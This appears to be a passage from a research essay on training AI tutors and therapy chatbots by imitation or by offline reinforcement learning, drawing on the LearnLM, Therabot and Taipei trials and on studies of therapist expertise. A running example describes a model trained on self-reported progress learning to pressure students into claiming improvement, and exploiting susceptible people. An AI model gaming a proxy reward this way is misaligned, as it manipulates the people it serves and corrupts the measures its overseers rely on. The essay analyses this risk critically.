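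Their comparison depends on how closely the recorded experts match the best possible policy. C* measures this by comparing how often the best policy takes each action in each situation with how often that action appears there in the records. It is the largest ratio of the first frequency to the second. Perfect experts have a C* of 1. In the running example, treated as a single situation, the best tutor always gives a hint and the practitioners give one 70% of the time, so C* is 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

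If C* is 1, learning from rewards has no general advantage over imitation. Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than roughly |S|·H/N, where |S| is the number of possible situations, H the horizon and N the number of recorded steps. Imitation already comes close to this limit. Its remaining errors all occur in situations missing from the records, for which there are no recorded rewards either.

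With imperfect experts, the upper bounds on the shortfall differ. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, and with the total reward for a course limited to 1, they are

imitation: (C* − 1)·H/2 + |S|·H/N

offline reinforcement learning: √(C*·|S|·H/N) + C*·|S|·H/N.

The term (C* − 1)·H/2 does not contain N, so recording more lessons by the same practitioners does not change it, whereas both terms in the second bound shrink towards zero. The square-root term shrinks slowly, however, so imitation can still have the better guarantee when records are scarce and the practitioners are nearly perfect.

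Kumar and colleagues identify conditions that favour learning from rewards over imitation, even when the data come from experts or near-experts. Rewards are more useful when they record only success or failure at the end, and when few situations require exactly the expert's action. The reward can then help to identify which choices mattered, while imitation gives every choice equal weight. On long tasks, offline reinforcement learning with sufficiently noisy records can even outperform imitation of an expert. Tests in mazes, robotic manipulation and Atari games supported the theory.

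Tutoring plausibly meets these conditions. The exam comes at the end, and in most turns several sensible messages would do equally well, but the response to a student's first sign of giving up may matter a great deal. The theory somewhat understates how well imitation can work, though, because it assumes that the copy acts at random in any situation missing from the records, whereas a language model can draw on everything else it has learned. Foster and colleagues' later results also suggest that imitation is less fragile over long courses.

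A further difference is that success in a maze is the actual goal, while a tutor's reward is usually a proxy. If the records in the running example include self-reported progress and there are enough of them, offline reinforcement learning will settle on pressure because of the 1% of cases in which practitioners pressured students. The method can pick out rare acts that raise the reward, whether they are a gifted teacher's best question or her worst habit. None of Kumar and colleagues' tests involved changing a person. The Taipei trial did, but it optimized only the choice of practice problems.

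### An AI tutor in UK classrooms

LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini models adapted for teaching. In 2025, students in UK schools did better on later problems after sessions with LearnLM than after sessions with human tutors. This is not clear evidence that an imitator can surpass the people it copies, because LearnLM is not simply a copy of human tutors.

The first LearnLM tutor was trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* that Google paid educators to teach learners by text chat and trained early versions on the transcripts. The team dropped the transcripts from later versions because they were "of limited value". The transcripts varied in quality and included remarks about the session running out of time, and human tutors behave considerably differently from how people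 expect an AI tutor to behave.

The team used constructed examples instead. In some, AI models played both tutor and learner, and the tutor model received information about the learner's mistake. Others were worked solutions to mathematics problems, rewritten as dialogues. Teachers also helped write a small set of conversations that showed all the behaviour the team wanted. The examples with more human input mainly taught style, such as when to pause or encourage, while the more synthetic ones taught the model to find and correct mistakes. This version therefore still mostly imitated lessons written for its training, and the team already considered reinforcement learning more promising.

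The team had added reinforcement learning by December 2024, according to *LearnLM* (2024). Human raters judged how well individual replies followed a teaching instruction, such as not revealing the answer, and a reward model trained on their judgments guided the reinforcement learning. The team found this significantly more effective than fine-tuning. Because the raters judged the replies rather than what students learned from them, this method did not optimize student outcomes either.

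*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, reports on the classroom trial, which used a later version of the model. The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools over seven weeks. When students in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform randomly gave them either a human tutor or LearnLM with a human tutor checking every message. The other students received a pre-written hint.

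The main difference was on the next topic, where students answered the first question correctly 66.2% of the time after a session with LearnLM, 60.7% after one with a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's advantage of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors has a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4, and the researchers put the probability that it is real at 93.6%. Students corrected their original mistake at almost the same rate with LearnLM (93.0%) as with human tutors (91.2%).

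The same 17 qualified teachers worked in both kinds of session. When supervising, they could edit or replace any draft before the student saw it. They approved 76.4% of the drafts with at most one or two characters changed, and a later review of their edits found five factual errors and nothing harmful in 3,617 drafts. But 44.3% of their edits adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM's questions continued after the student had lost patience. One teacher described students who had the answer and wanted to leave but kept getting questions about why it was right. Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone or made the message more personal.

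The platform also helped LearnLM with diagnosis. It supplied the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, and instructed the model to guide the student with questions. A model that can't tell 20 misconceptions apart would do much better with that information.

The trial is therefore decent evidence that these teachers taught at least as well with LearnLM's drafts as without them, and probably somewhat better. It may understate the benefit, since several teachers said they had picked up new ways of questioning from the drafts, which they could have used when teaching alone. But it is weak evidence that an imitator can surpass practitioners, because the model's training included reinforcement learning and teachers could step in to rescue any session that was going badly. Stanford SCALE's *Homework helper or AI tutor* warns more generally that the evidence for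 AI tutoring gets thinner as humans become less directly involved.

*StudentBench* (2026), a later, much larger comparison from the company Handshake AI, measured how much 2,383 people improved on questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. AI tutoring and expert human tutoring produced statistically equivalent gains, and the best AI tutor was ahead on average in five of the seven areas tested. This makes it hard to argue that AI tutors as a whole are still below human level, at least for test preparation. But the study compared finished tutors rather than training methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of imitation. To do that, researchers would have to fine-tune a model on one group of teachers' messages, without any reward, and then randomly assign students to the model or to those same teachers.

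## Whether imitation passes on practitioners' mistakes

Imitation averages out people's random lapses but keeps the mistakes they share. It can also carry over behavior that was fine in its original setting but is wrong in the new one. Both problems are easiest to see in Therabot, a therapy chatbot that a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth College began building in 2019. They discarded two versions because of what those versions had learned from the training examples.

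### From forum posts to written dialogues

The team first trained Therabot on online conversations in which people talked to each other about their mental health. O'Donnell (2025) reports in MIT Technology Review that when a user told this version they were depressed, it tended to reply that it was depressed too. It even expressed suicidal thoughts of its own, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025). The model was imitating its training data accurately, since people who answer posts about depression on peer-support forums are often depressed themselves. Those people weren't making a mistake, because hearing from someone in the same situation can be comforting, but the developers had trained the model to imitate peers when they needed it to act as a therapist.

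Tutoring records pose the same risk, because the student is often wrong. *Regressive Side Effects of Training Language Models to Mimic Student Misconceptions* (Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk, 2024) trained language models on dialogues between students and tutors to reproduce the students' errors. The models then did worse on general tests of factual knowledge and reasoning. Putting a special marker before the students' turns, to signal when errors were wanted, recovered only part of the loss. A simpler precaution is to train only on the teacher's messages, as *TACT* did, so that the model sees the student's errors as context but isn't trained to predict them. LearnLM made very few factual errors in the UK classroom trial, so training for tutoring need not ruin accuracy.

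Therabot's second version learned from transcripts of real therapy, so it had the right role to copy. O'Donnell reports that it murmured encouragement to go on and then traced the user's problems to their mother. The murmurs are expected from imitation, because a therapist says "mm-hm" many times an hour to show that she is listening, and it easily becomes the most probable next message even though it is useless in a text chat. The remarks about mothers are harder to explain. Some therapists may overuse that interpretation, or they may have reached it after weeks of listening, while a model can produce the same sentence without that work.

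For the third version, the team had experts write the dialogues. Nicholas Jacobson, the psychologist who leads the project, told Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now* that more than 100 people had spent 100,000 hours developing the system. For the trial, the team fine-tuned two openly available language models, Falcon and Llama 2, on these dialogues. The dialogues demonstrate cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. If a user avoids people out of social anxiety, for example, Therabot explains why facing the fear helps and suggests a series of steps, starting with an easy one.

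Writers can also cover situations that rarely appear in recordings. For example, if a user says "I love you", Therabot asks what makes them feel that way instead of saying it back. A panel can write as many examples of this restraint as training requires.

The dialogues may not account for all of the improvement, because language models also became far more capable over the same years. Jacobson thinks a newer underlying model mainly adds intelligence, while the training data determine how the chatbot behaves. The two failures partly support this view, since a more intelligent model trained on the same forums would presumably still have expressed despair, and more fluently.

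Written dialogues can still omit part of what a practitioner does. Dominic Candido, a psychologist with no role in the project, told Valley News (2026) that he is available to patients for emergencies but deliberately not for questions between sessions, because he thinks constant access can make them dependent. Dialogue doesn't record this choice, so a model could copy every sentence he has ever said to a patient and still answer questions between sessions.

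### What the trial can and cannot show

Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested the third version in a randomized trial, published in NEJM AI as *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. The 210 participants were adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot, with daily prompts to use it for four weeks and optional use for four more, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

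On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, the Therabot group's average score fell by 6.1 points in four weeks, compared with 2.6 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the drops were 7.9 and 4.2. For anxiety, the groups differed by 0.84 standard deviations at four weeks and 0.79 at eight. For concerns about weight, the differences were 0.82 and 0.63. According to The Mental Elf's review of the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a drop of 5 points on the depression scale is clinically meaningful. The Therabot group's average drop was larger than that, but people on the waiting list also improved, and the gap between the groups was 3.5 to 3.7 points.

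In *Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson* (The Dartmouth, 2025), Jacobson said the reductions were as large as those from a full course of in-person therapy. But almost any treatment looks good compared with a waiting list. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 333 trials of therapy for depression and found that therapy beat a waiting list by 0.95 standard deviations but usual care by only 0.63. The difference seems to come from the comparison groups, because people receiving usual care improved by 0.64 standard deviations and people on waiting lists by only 0.37, perhaps because some of them put off changing until treatment begins. A fair comparison between Therabot and human therapy would therefore need both in the same trial. Jacobson was planning such a trial in April 2025,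 but in August 2026 Therabot was still available only inside research studies.

The trial had other weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and about 27% were already receiving some other treatment. In a letter in MindSite News' *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, a psychologist objects that the person who developed the chatbot also tested it. Staff read the chatbot's replies after they were sent and stepped in 15 times over safety and 13 times to correct something inappropriate, so the trial tested a supervised chatbot. Eight weeks is also too short to show the lasting benefit that the argument for imitation depends on.

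The trial also did not test whether the expert dialogues were worth writing, which would require comparing Therabot with an ordinary chatbot. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for a different product. The researchers assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks. Relative to no intervention, the therapy chatbot reduced depression on the main scale by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT by 0.44, and the therapy chatbot did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure. But its makers had shaped it with instructions instead of fine-tuning, only 39% of its users completed all their sessions, and the study was a small pilot. The results give a reason to test whether Therabot would outperform ChatGPT, but they don't settle the question.

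Later evidence on similar products also shows smaller benefits than Therabot's results did. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations for depression across ten studies. It found practically no benefit for anxiety across eight studies, though Therabot had done well on anxiety.

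The trial did test imitation in one useful respect. According to Valley News, the team has never trained Therabot on study participants' conversations. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial, told the newspaper that the team optimizes for "measures of human wellbeing", but Jacobson describes fine-tuning on what experts wrote. If Jacobson's description is right, the trial used symptom scores to measure how well imitation worked, not to reward Therabot for particular messages.

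### Whether experience makes a better model to copy

There is little evidence that a developer who wants recordings of good therapy should start with the most experienced therapists. In *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016), Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues followed 170 therapists at a university counselling centre for an average of almost five years each. (This is not the Goldberg who built models of psychologists' diagnoses in 1970.) The therapists' 6,591 patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire about symptoms, relationships and work before every session. The researchers measured each patient's improvement from first session to last and checked whether a therapist's later patients improved more than earlier ones.

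Patients improved slightly less as their therapists gained experience. The average patient improved by 0.94 standard deviations, and that figure shrank by 0.012 with each year of the therapist's experience. Each extra year meant about one fewer successful treatment per 148 patients. The decline persisted when the researchers adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, how long they stayed in therapy, and the therapist's age and caseload. About 39% of therapists had an upward trend, but half of therapists had 19 patients or fewer in the data, so many individual trends must be noise.

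According to FORRT's database of replications, a German replication of *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* (Germer and colleagues, 2022) found largely no association between experience and outcome. *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention* (Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues, 2026) covered 71 therapists who wrote feedback to 4,589 people working through an online depression programme. The number of clients a therapist had already treated made no difference there either.

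Despite these findings, a model that copied the counselling centre's average therapist well would be copying reasonable treatment. Patients there improved about as much as patients in clinical trials, even if some would have recovered anyway. But a developer can't assume that a therapist with twenty years' practice has learned more from it about helping patients than one with five.

### Why practice may fail to teach

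*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the standard account of when experience produces sound judgment. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and people must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Chess meets both conditions. Giving hints to a student meets them in part, because the tutor soon sees whether the student solves the next equation but has to wait months for the end-of-year results.

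Therapists get much poorer feedback. A therapist who decides to ask about a client's brother sees how the client reacts, but rarely learns whether the client was better off a year later, and never learns what would have happened without the question. Tracey, Wampold and colleagues (2014) argue in *Expertise in Psychotherapy* that this lack of usable feedback is a main reason therapists don't become more expert. Goldberg and colleagues cite other research showing that therapists overestimate how effective they are and often fail to notice when a case is going badly.

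Ignorance of results doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because therapists at the counselling centre could see every patient's scores as they came in and still didn't improve. Most patients were getting better whatever their therapist did, so a therapist couldn't work out from the scores which of the many things she had said last week had helped. The centre also let therapists decide how to use the scores.

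Therapists did improve with experience on one measure, early dropout. The odds that a patient quit after one or two sessions fell by about 2% with each year of a therapist's experience. Dropout is also the one outcome that every therapist sees quickly and clearly. The effect is tiny, and it was weaker when the researchers measured experience by number of patients instead of years, but it fits the idea that practitioners learn from the feedback they get. Keeping patients in treatment usually helps them, but retention is still a proxy for benefit. Therapists' work may have rewarded them for retention, and a model that imitates experienced therapists copies whatever they learned from it, even though the imitation loss contains no such reward.

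Better feedback seems to help when an organization acts on it. In *Creating a Climate for Therapist Improvement*, Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and colleagues (2016) studied an agency that tracked outcomes, discussed cases that weren't progressing and encouraged deliberate practice. *Does Practice Make Perfect?* describes deliberate practice as a sustained effort to improve, with a coach's guidance, immediate feedback and repeated rehearsal outside sessions. Over seven years, 153 therapists treated 5,128 patients, and outcomes improved by 0.035 standard deviations a year. At that rate, the total gain would be about a quarter of a standard deviation. Individual therapists improved almost as fast as the agency did, so the gain didn't come simply from hiring better ones. The study had no comparison agency, so something else may have contributed.

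There is little evidence about which part of such a programme works. *The role of deliberate practice in the development of highly effective psychotherapists* (Chow, Miller and colleagues, 2015) found that, in a group of 17 therapists, those who spent more time improving their skills had better results. According to FORRT's entry on the original paper, a replication by Janse and colleagues (2022) found that the total time therapists said they spent on learning activities did not predict outcomes. Hours of study may matter less than what a therapist practises and whether anyone checks the results. The agency's recordings from year seven would probably be only slightly better training data than those from year one.

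### Credentials and reputation

Somebody has to decide whose conduct goes into the training set. Formal qualifications are easy to verify, but they predict little. Chow and colleagues found no link between a therapist's highest qualification and clients' results. In the first of the three trials that Heinrich and colleagues analysed, the people writing feedback had psychology degrees but no qualification as psychotherapists. Clients of the typical feedback writer improved by 4.0 points on the depression questionnaire, compared with 3.4 and 3.1 in the other two trials, where the therapists had a full or provisional licence. These results suggest that a licence isn't what makes someone effective in a highly structured programme. They don't show that a licence makes people worse, because the trials ran in different years with different admission rules.

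Observers can also rate how well a therapist performs the method. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, 22 of 29 therapists passed a competence threshold in standardized role-plays, and those with more years of experience did no better than the rest. Such a threshold is still useful because it excludes people who can't deliver the treatment at all. A licence also makes someone accountable for misconduct, and a developer would want examples from people who behave as though they will be held accountable.

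Copying the practitioners whom others admire is riskier. Colleagues seldom see each other's results, and therapists tend to overrate themselves. If the developer chooses practitioners whom clients admire, the training indirectly relies on user ratings again. Goodyear, Wampold and colleagues argue in *Psychotherapy Expertise Should Mean Superior Outcomes and Demonstrable Improvement Over Time* that the profession should drop such standards. They think "expert" should describe a therapist whose clients do better and whose results keep improving, which neither long experience nor skilled performance in sessions guarantees.

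### Choosing by results

Taking that advice requires telling the better therapists from the lucky ones. At the counselling centre, differences between therapists accounted for about 1% of the variation in how much patients improved. If that share is ρ and each therapist has n patients, the reliability of a therapist's average result is

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ at 0.01 and 19 patients per therapist, the reliability is 0.16, so about five sixths of the variation in therapists' averages is chance. The table shows the true advantage a developer could expect from choosing the tenth of therapists with the best averages, measured in standard deviations of patient improvement. It assumes that skill is normally distributed and that all therapists see similar patients. The table includes a 5% column because therapists differ more in other settings. Heinrich and colleagues cite studies of face-to-face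 therapy in which therapists account for up to 15% of the variation in outcomes, although in their own online data the figure for symptom change was below 1%.

| Patients per therapist | Advantage if therapists account for 1% | Advantage if therapists account for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 360 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

Even a model that copied the chosen therapists perfectly would gain no more than this. At 1%, a developer could spend years collecting results and get a model barely better than one trained on all the therapists.

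Selecting practitioners by their results also brings outcome data back into imitation, which was attractive because it didn't need such data. Suppose that in the running example a developer must copy one of two tutors. Anna gives hints 70% of the time and answers the other 30%. Ben gives hints 60% of the time and pressures students to say they have improved the other 40%. On self-reported progress, Ben averages 0.72 and Anna 0.57, so a developer who selects on that measure copies Ben, and the model pressures students in two messages out of five. The imitation loss still doesn't depend on outcomes, but the reward has already affected training because the developer used it to choose whom to imitate.

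Anna does better than Ben on the exam, but only by 0.61 to 0.58. If students' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and each tutor has 19 students, Ben will come out ahead by luck about one time in three. A better measure therefore reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

Selection has the advantage over reinforcement learning of being slower and easier to inspect. The developer compares two people, chooses once and can read the chosen tutor's lessons before training anything. Anyone who reads ten of Ben's messages will probably notice the pressure. Finding a habit that appears in 1% of messages takes more reading, but a random sample of 300 messages has a 95% chance of including at least one case. The developer can then delete those messages or ask Ben about them. A single round of selection also can't push the model beyond what Ben already does. Reinforcement learning on self-reported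 progress would continue to 100%, and repeating the selection on the model's own output would move in the same direction.

Choosing one candidate out of ten conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information from the outcomes to the model. That is far too little to specify a subtle method of influencing people, so any such method must already be present in one of the candidates, where a reader might find it. But if the outcome measure is bad, 3.3 bits is enough to pick the worst candidate.

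### Writing an ideal instead

Therabot's developers had experts write what a therapist should say, so they didn't have to choose among real practitioners. Google's team similarly dropped its tutoring transcripts and built examples for LearnLM. A panel writing examples can leave out the murmurs, the tired encouragement and Ben's pressure, and it can argue over a doubtful line before a model learns it.

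But the panel's members come from the same profession. If therapists don't find out which of their choices helped, the dialogues they write will contain their shared beliefs about what helps, including the wrong ones. These mistakes may be even harder to spot in written dialogues than in recordings, because a real client may ignore a clever question or take offence at it, while an expert writing both sides may be tempted to have the client reach the insight on cue. A model trained on such cooperative clients may be poorly prepared for one who gives a noncommittal reply such as "I suppose".

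Outcome data can correct this without rewarding single messages. A team can write dialogues, train a model on them, test it in a trial, read the conversations that went badly and revise the dialogues. Each round takes months, and people decide what to change and why. The team is still selecting by results, because it keeps the revisions that seem to work, and a trial that measures only what users say about themselves could steer the writers towards Ben's methods. But the writers would first have to write out the pressure in full, and their colleagues would read it.

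How much to spend on finding the best practitioners then depends on how much their results differ. If therapists account for only 1% of the variation in outcomes, developers lose almost nothing by using a written ideal instead of ranking therapists by results, and the money is better spent on testing. In a field where a few teachers reliably get much better results than the rest, recordings of those teachers may contain something that no panel would think to write.

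## Adapting to the individual person

A good teacher says different things to different students, often for reasons that a transcript doesn't show. She may hear that a student's voice has gone flat, or remember that he failed a test last week. A model trained on her messages has only the text, so it can learn to respond only to the differences between people that the text records.

This problem would remain even if the model copied perfectly and had unlimited data, because greater capability doesn't help when the information is missing. In the earlier example of the 20 misconceptions, the student's working contained the information, so a more capable model could have used it.

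### The average of two right responses

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between the expert's policy and the copy's the "imitation gap". Let s be the full situation as the teacher knows it, and o the part that the model can see. They prove that ideal imitation ends with

π̂(a | o) = the average of π*(a | s) over all situations s that look like o,

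where π* is the teacher's policy and each situation counts as often as it occurs. *RAIL* (2026) gives a condition under which the gap closes: given o, the teacher's extra knowledge must make no difference to what she does.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the students who type "I don't get it" are discouraged and need an easier problem, while 40% haven't really tried and need to go back to the one they have. Their teacher can tell the two groups apart by their voices. The right response leads to an average exam score of 0.8 and the wrong one to 0.4. A model trained to imitate the teacher receives only the typed words, so it offers the easier problem 60% of the time to both groups. It is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases.

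| Policy | Right response | Average exam score |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher | 100% | 0.80 |
| A perfect copy | 52% | 0.61 |
| The copy at a temperature near 0 | 60% | 0.64 |
| Ask "What have you tried so far?" first | 100% | 0.75 |

Lowering the sampling temperature helps a little on average, but then every student who hasn't tried gets an easier problem. Asking first whether the student has tried would be much better, even after subtracting 0.05 for lost time. But the imitating model won't ask, because an expert who already has the information never demonstrates how to get it, as *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) explains.

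An AI trained to imitate an expert can do worse than a cautious beginner. In a game that Weihs and colleagues describe, one of four doors gives 1 point but needs a code that the player must work out. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2, and only the expert knows which is which. The expert always opens the best door, but the AI lacks that knowledge, so it opens one of those three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. It would have gained 1 point by working out the code.

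A model may also learn a false cue. If the teacher happens to see most of her discouraged students in the evening, the model can learn to offer easier problems after six o'clock. Her own earlier messages are a more misleading cue. By her third message, her gentle or brisk tone reflects what she heard in the student's voice, so the model learns to continue in the conversation's existing tone. But when the model does the teaching, the earlier messages are its own. It based the first one on a guess about the student, and it then treats that guess as evidence. In the example, 48% of students would start with the wrong treatment, and many of them would keep getting it.

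### Better records, or a teacher who sees less

Practitioners also adapt to each person, so a model trained to imitate them could learn to do the same from richer records. The imitation loss does not restrict the situation to text. If the record includes the student's voice, past lessons and test results, the model can learn how the teacher responds to each of them. *TACT* already gave its model a profile of the learner.

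The reply works only for information that the model will also have when it teaches. A text chatbot can't hear a student's tone of voice, even if its developers collected many recordings. Using more details about each student also leaves fewer examples of each kind of student. Ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 kinds, and the model has to generalize to kinds it has rarely seen. The same facts can also show who gives in easily to pressure, and the model could exploit this if training rewards it for the person's reactions.

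Developers can also close the gap by having teachers write demonstrations while seeing only what the model will see. A teacher who can't hear the student has to ask what he has tried, and the model can copy the question. In one of their simulated tasks, Weihs and colleagues found that imitators learned better policies from teachers whose view was closest to the imitators' own. The same precaution applies to DAgger, in which teachers review the model's own lessons and supply the messages they would have sent. These teachers should not know the students personally, because their corrections would then depend on things the model can't see. The drawback is that teachers work with less information than usual, so the model doesn't learn whatever they do better in person.

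Neither remedy helps if the information a model receives doesn't affect its replies. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025) tested this with 75 moments from sessions in which parents helped their children solve equations. Each prompt listed the student's correct steps, wrong steps, hints, the skills involved and the best next step. The researchers removed one of these at a time and measured how much the replies changed. Across 1,350 replies from three models, only removing the student's errors made a significant difference, and only for Llama3-70B (p = .035).

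Even that result could be luck, since 15 independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about half the time. But the test was very demanding, because it compared each change with the typical distance between randomly paired replies, most of which answered different problems. A model could respond sensibly to an error and still fail the test. The models also date from 2024, and nobody had fine-tuned them on tutoring, so the study is weak evidence of how well a current imitator would adapt.

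The UK classroom trial of LearnLM gives better evidence of the weakness. The teachers who corrected the pace and tone of its drafts were reading the same chat, so at least some of the cues were available to the model.

### How the Taipei algorithm worked

Another way to adapt is to measure how each person is doing and act on that outcome data. The main evidence is the Taipei trial, which compared Python practice problems chosen by an algorithm with a fixed sequence.

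Chung and colleagues describe a student's progress in each module with three numbers. One, c₂, is the number of serious attempts that the student would still need on a standard problem after mastering the material. Another, c₁, is the number of extra attempts needed at the start, and τ is the speed at which those extra attempts disappear. If E is the number of attempts the student needs now, then after a problem of difficulty a, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard), it becomes

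E′ = c₂ + (E − c₂)·e^(−τ(1.2 + a)).

The researchers wrote this formula by hand, and it assumes that harder problems teach more.

The algorithm can't observe any of these numbers, so it uses a language model's count of the student's serious attempts at each problem. The count ignores resubmissions that only fixed typos or formatting. It explained 14% of the variation in learning outcomes, compared with 8% for the raw number of submissions. The algorithm treats the count as a draw from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.9·E′·(1 + a).

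It then uses a particle filter, which keeps a list of candidate values for the three numbers and a probability for each candidate. After every problem, the filter multiplies each probability by how likely the observed number of attempts is under that candidate, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose two candidates are equally likely, both with c₁ = 3 and c₂ = 1, but one is a fast learner (τ = 0.5) and the other a slow one (τ = 0.1). After one medium problem, the fast learner should have needed 3.6 attempts on average and the slow one 6.1. The probability that the student is slow rises from 50% to 66% if she took six attempts, and falls to 28% if she took three.

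A planner chooses the difficulty of the next problem. Its target depends on how much of the initial gap, c₁, remains. The target is easy above 60%, medium down to 40%, hard down to 20% and very hard below that. A problem at the target difficulty scores 1, and the score drops by 0.25 for each level away from the target. For each of the four difficulties, the planner simulates the next ten problems 50 times, adds up the scores in each run and picks the difficulty with the highest average total. It plans again after the next problem. In the example, the fast learner has 33% of the gap left and should get a hard problem, while the slow learner has 80% left and should get an easy one.

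The researchers based the target levels on their knowledge of teaching and a small pilot, not on exam results, and used the students' data to see where each student stood relative to those levels. The trial is therefore better evidence for measuring students closely and acting on the measurements than for rewarding a model for exam scores. Even with this hand-built score, a standard reinforcement learning method learned in simulation to set the hardest level every time, until the researchers strengthened a penalty for starting too hard.

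### What the trial leaves open

The algorithm's advantage of 0.15 standard deviations on the unassisted exam equals about 3.5 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.28 standard deviations. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, and students with some Python experience gained almost nothing. The algorithm's students solved the same number of problems as the comparison group but spent longer on them and made more attempts, which statistically accounts for nearly all of the gain. The main analysis left out 154 final-year students, for whom the algorithm started a month late. Including them lowers the estimate to 0.11, which is no longer statistically significant.

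A fixed sequence is a weak baseline. In the researchers' simulations, it consisted of nine easy problems followed by two at each higher level. A teacher who saw a student racing through the easy problems would have skipped ahead, so the trial doesn't show that the algorithm adapts better than a teacher would. Chung and colleagues list 31 earlier comparisons of adaptive teaching systems, of which 14 found a significant benefit, 12 found none and 5 gave mixed or conditional results. Only five used a human expert as a comparison. The algorithm did significantly better in four of those, but two of the four also compared it with random choice, so the benefit in those two may have been over random choice rather than over the expert.

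The planner never chose any words, so it could not have learned to explain better or to pressure a student. The researchers separately varied the chatbot's instructions among three teaching styles, based on discovery, drill or friendly companionship, and found no significant difference in exam scores. However, the comparison had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15.

Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prompt*, came closer to optimizing the tutor's words. Their system learned to choose among 20 sets of tutoring instructions by subject and topic, using a language model's ratings of the conversations as its reward. In simulation, it scored 0.694, against 0.647 for the platform's usual instructions. With 359 Dutch high-school students, the two scored about the same on that rating (0.565 and 0.569), and the researchers found no significant improvement in learning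 outcomes. The study doesn't test personalization directly, because the system didn't adapt its choice to the individual student, but it shows that much of a gain in simulation can disappear with real students.

### Better matching, or just more of something

Students in Taipei who had the algorithm also got harder problems on average, and perhaps everyone would have benefited from harder problems. Chung and colleagues argue against this using their pilot, which set difficulty at random and found no significant link between difficulty and exam scores. But that analysis covered only 28 students, and the estimated benefit was large, with a very wide margin of error. A better argument is that harder problems in the pilot seemed to help experienced students most, whereas the gain in the main trial went to beginners.

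The closest counterpart in therapy has the same difficulty. In *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression*, Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 30 clinicians in English health services to one of two ways of choosing patients' treatment. One group followed national guidelines, which start most people on short guided self-help. The other group saw recommendations from an algorithm that used each patient's symptoms, personality traits, employment and ethnicity to estimate their chance of recovery, and recommended going straight to longer psychotherapy if the outlook was poor. Among patients with clinical depression at the start, 52.3% recovered in the algorithm group and 45.1% in the guidelines group.

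But 57% of the algorithm's patients received the more intensive therapy, compared with 29% under the guidelines. Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge that this increase, rather than the matching, may explain the result. The subgroup results favour that explanation, because patients with a poor outlook, whom the algorithm was supposed to help most, did not benefit significantly (39.4% against 33.8%), while the others did (58.3% against 48.3%). However, only 225 patients had a poor outlook, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit for them.

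Researchers could separate the effect of matching from the effect of quantity by giving each person in the control group a sequence that the algorithm had chosen for somebody else. Both groups would then get the same overall mixture of difficulties or therapies, but only one would get sequences chosen for them individually. Researchers would also need a group with a practitioner to find out whether an algorithm adapts better than a practitioner does. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, a trial protocol, includes such a comparison. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses back-pain patients' daily step counts to decide how much therapist contact each of them gets, and the control group receives ten standard telephone sessions with a therapist.

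### The cost of learning from delayed outcomes

Finding effects of this size takes many people. For a trial with two equal groups, the number needed in each is

n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For d = 0.15, the formula gives about 700 people per group. Taipei had about 385, so it had only a slightly better than even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it found. Significant results from trials with such odds tend to overstate the true effect.

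Adjusting for what researchers know about students beforehand reduces the number by the share of variation in scores that this knowledge explains. Background, school and year group explained about 25% of the variation in Taipei, which would bring 700 down to about 520. Prior scores on a similar exam would probably help more. The table gives the numbers before adjustment.

| What the trial compares | Effect | People per group |
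|---|---|---|
| A whole adaptive sequence with a fixed one | 0.15 | 700 |
| A change with a third of that effect | 0.05 | 6,300 |
| Two versions of a single message | 0.01 | 157,000 |
| The benefit for one half of students with the benefit for the other half | 0.15 | 2,800 |

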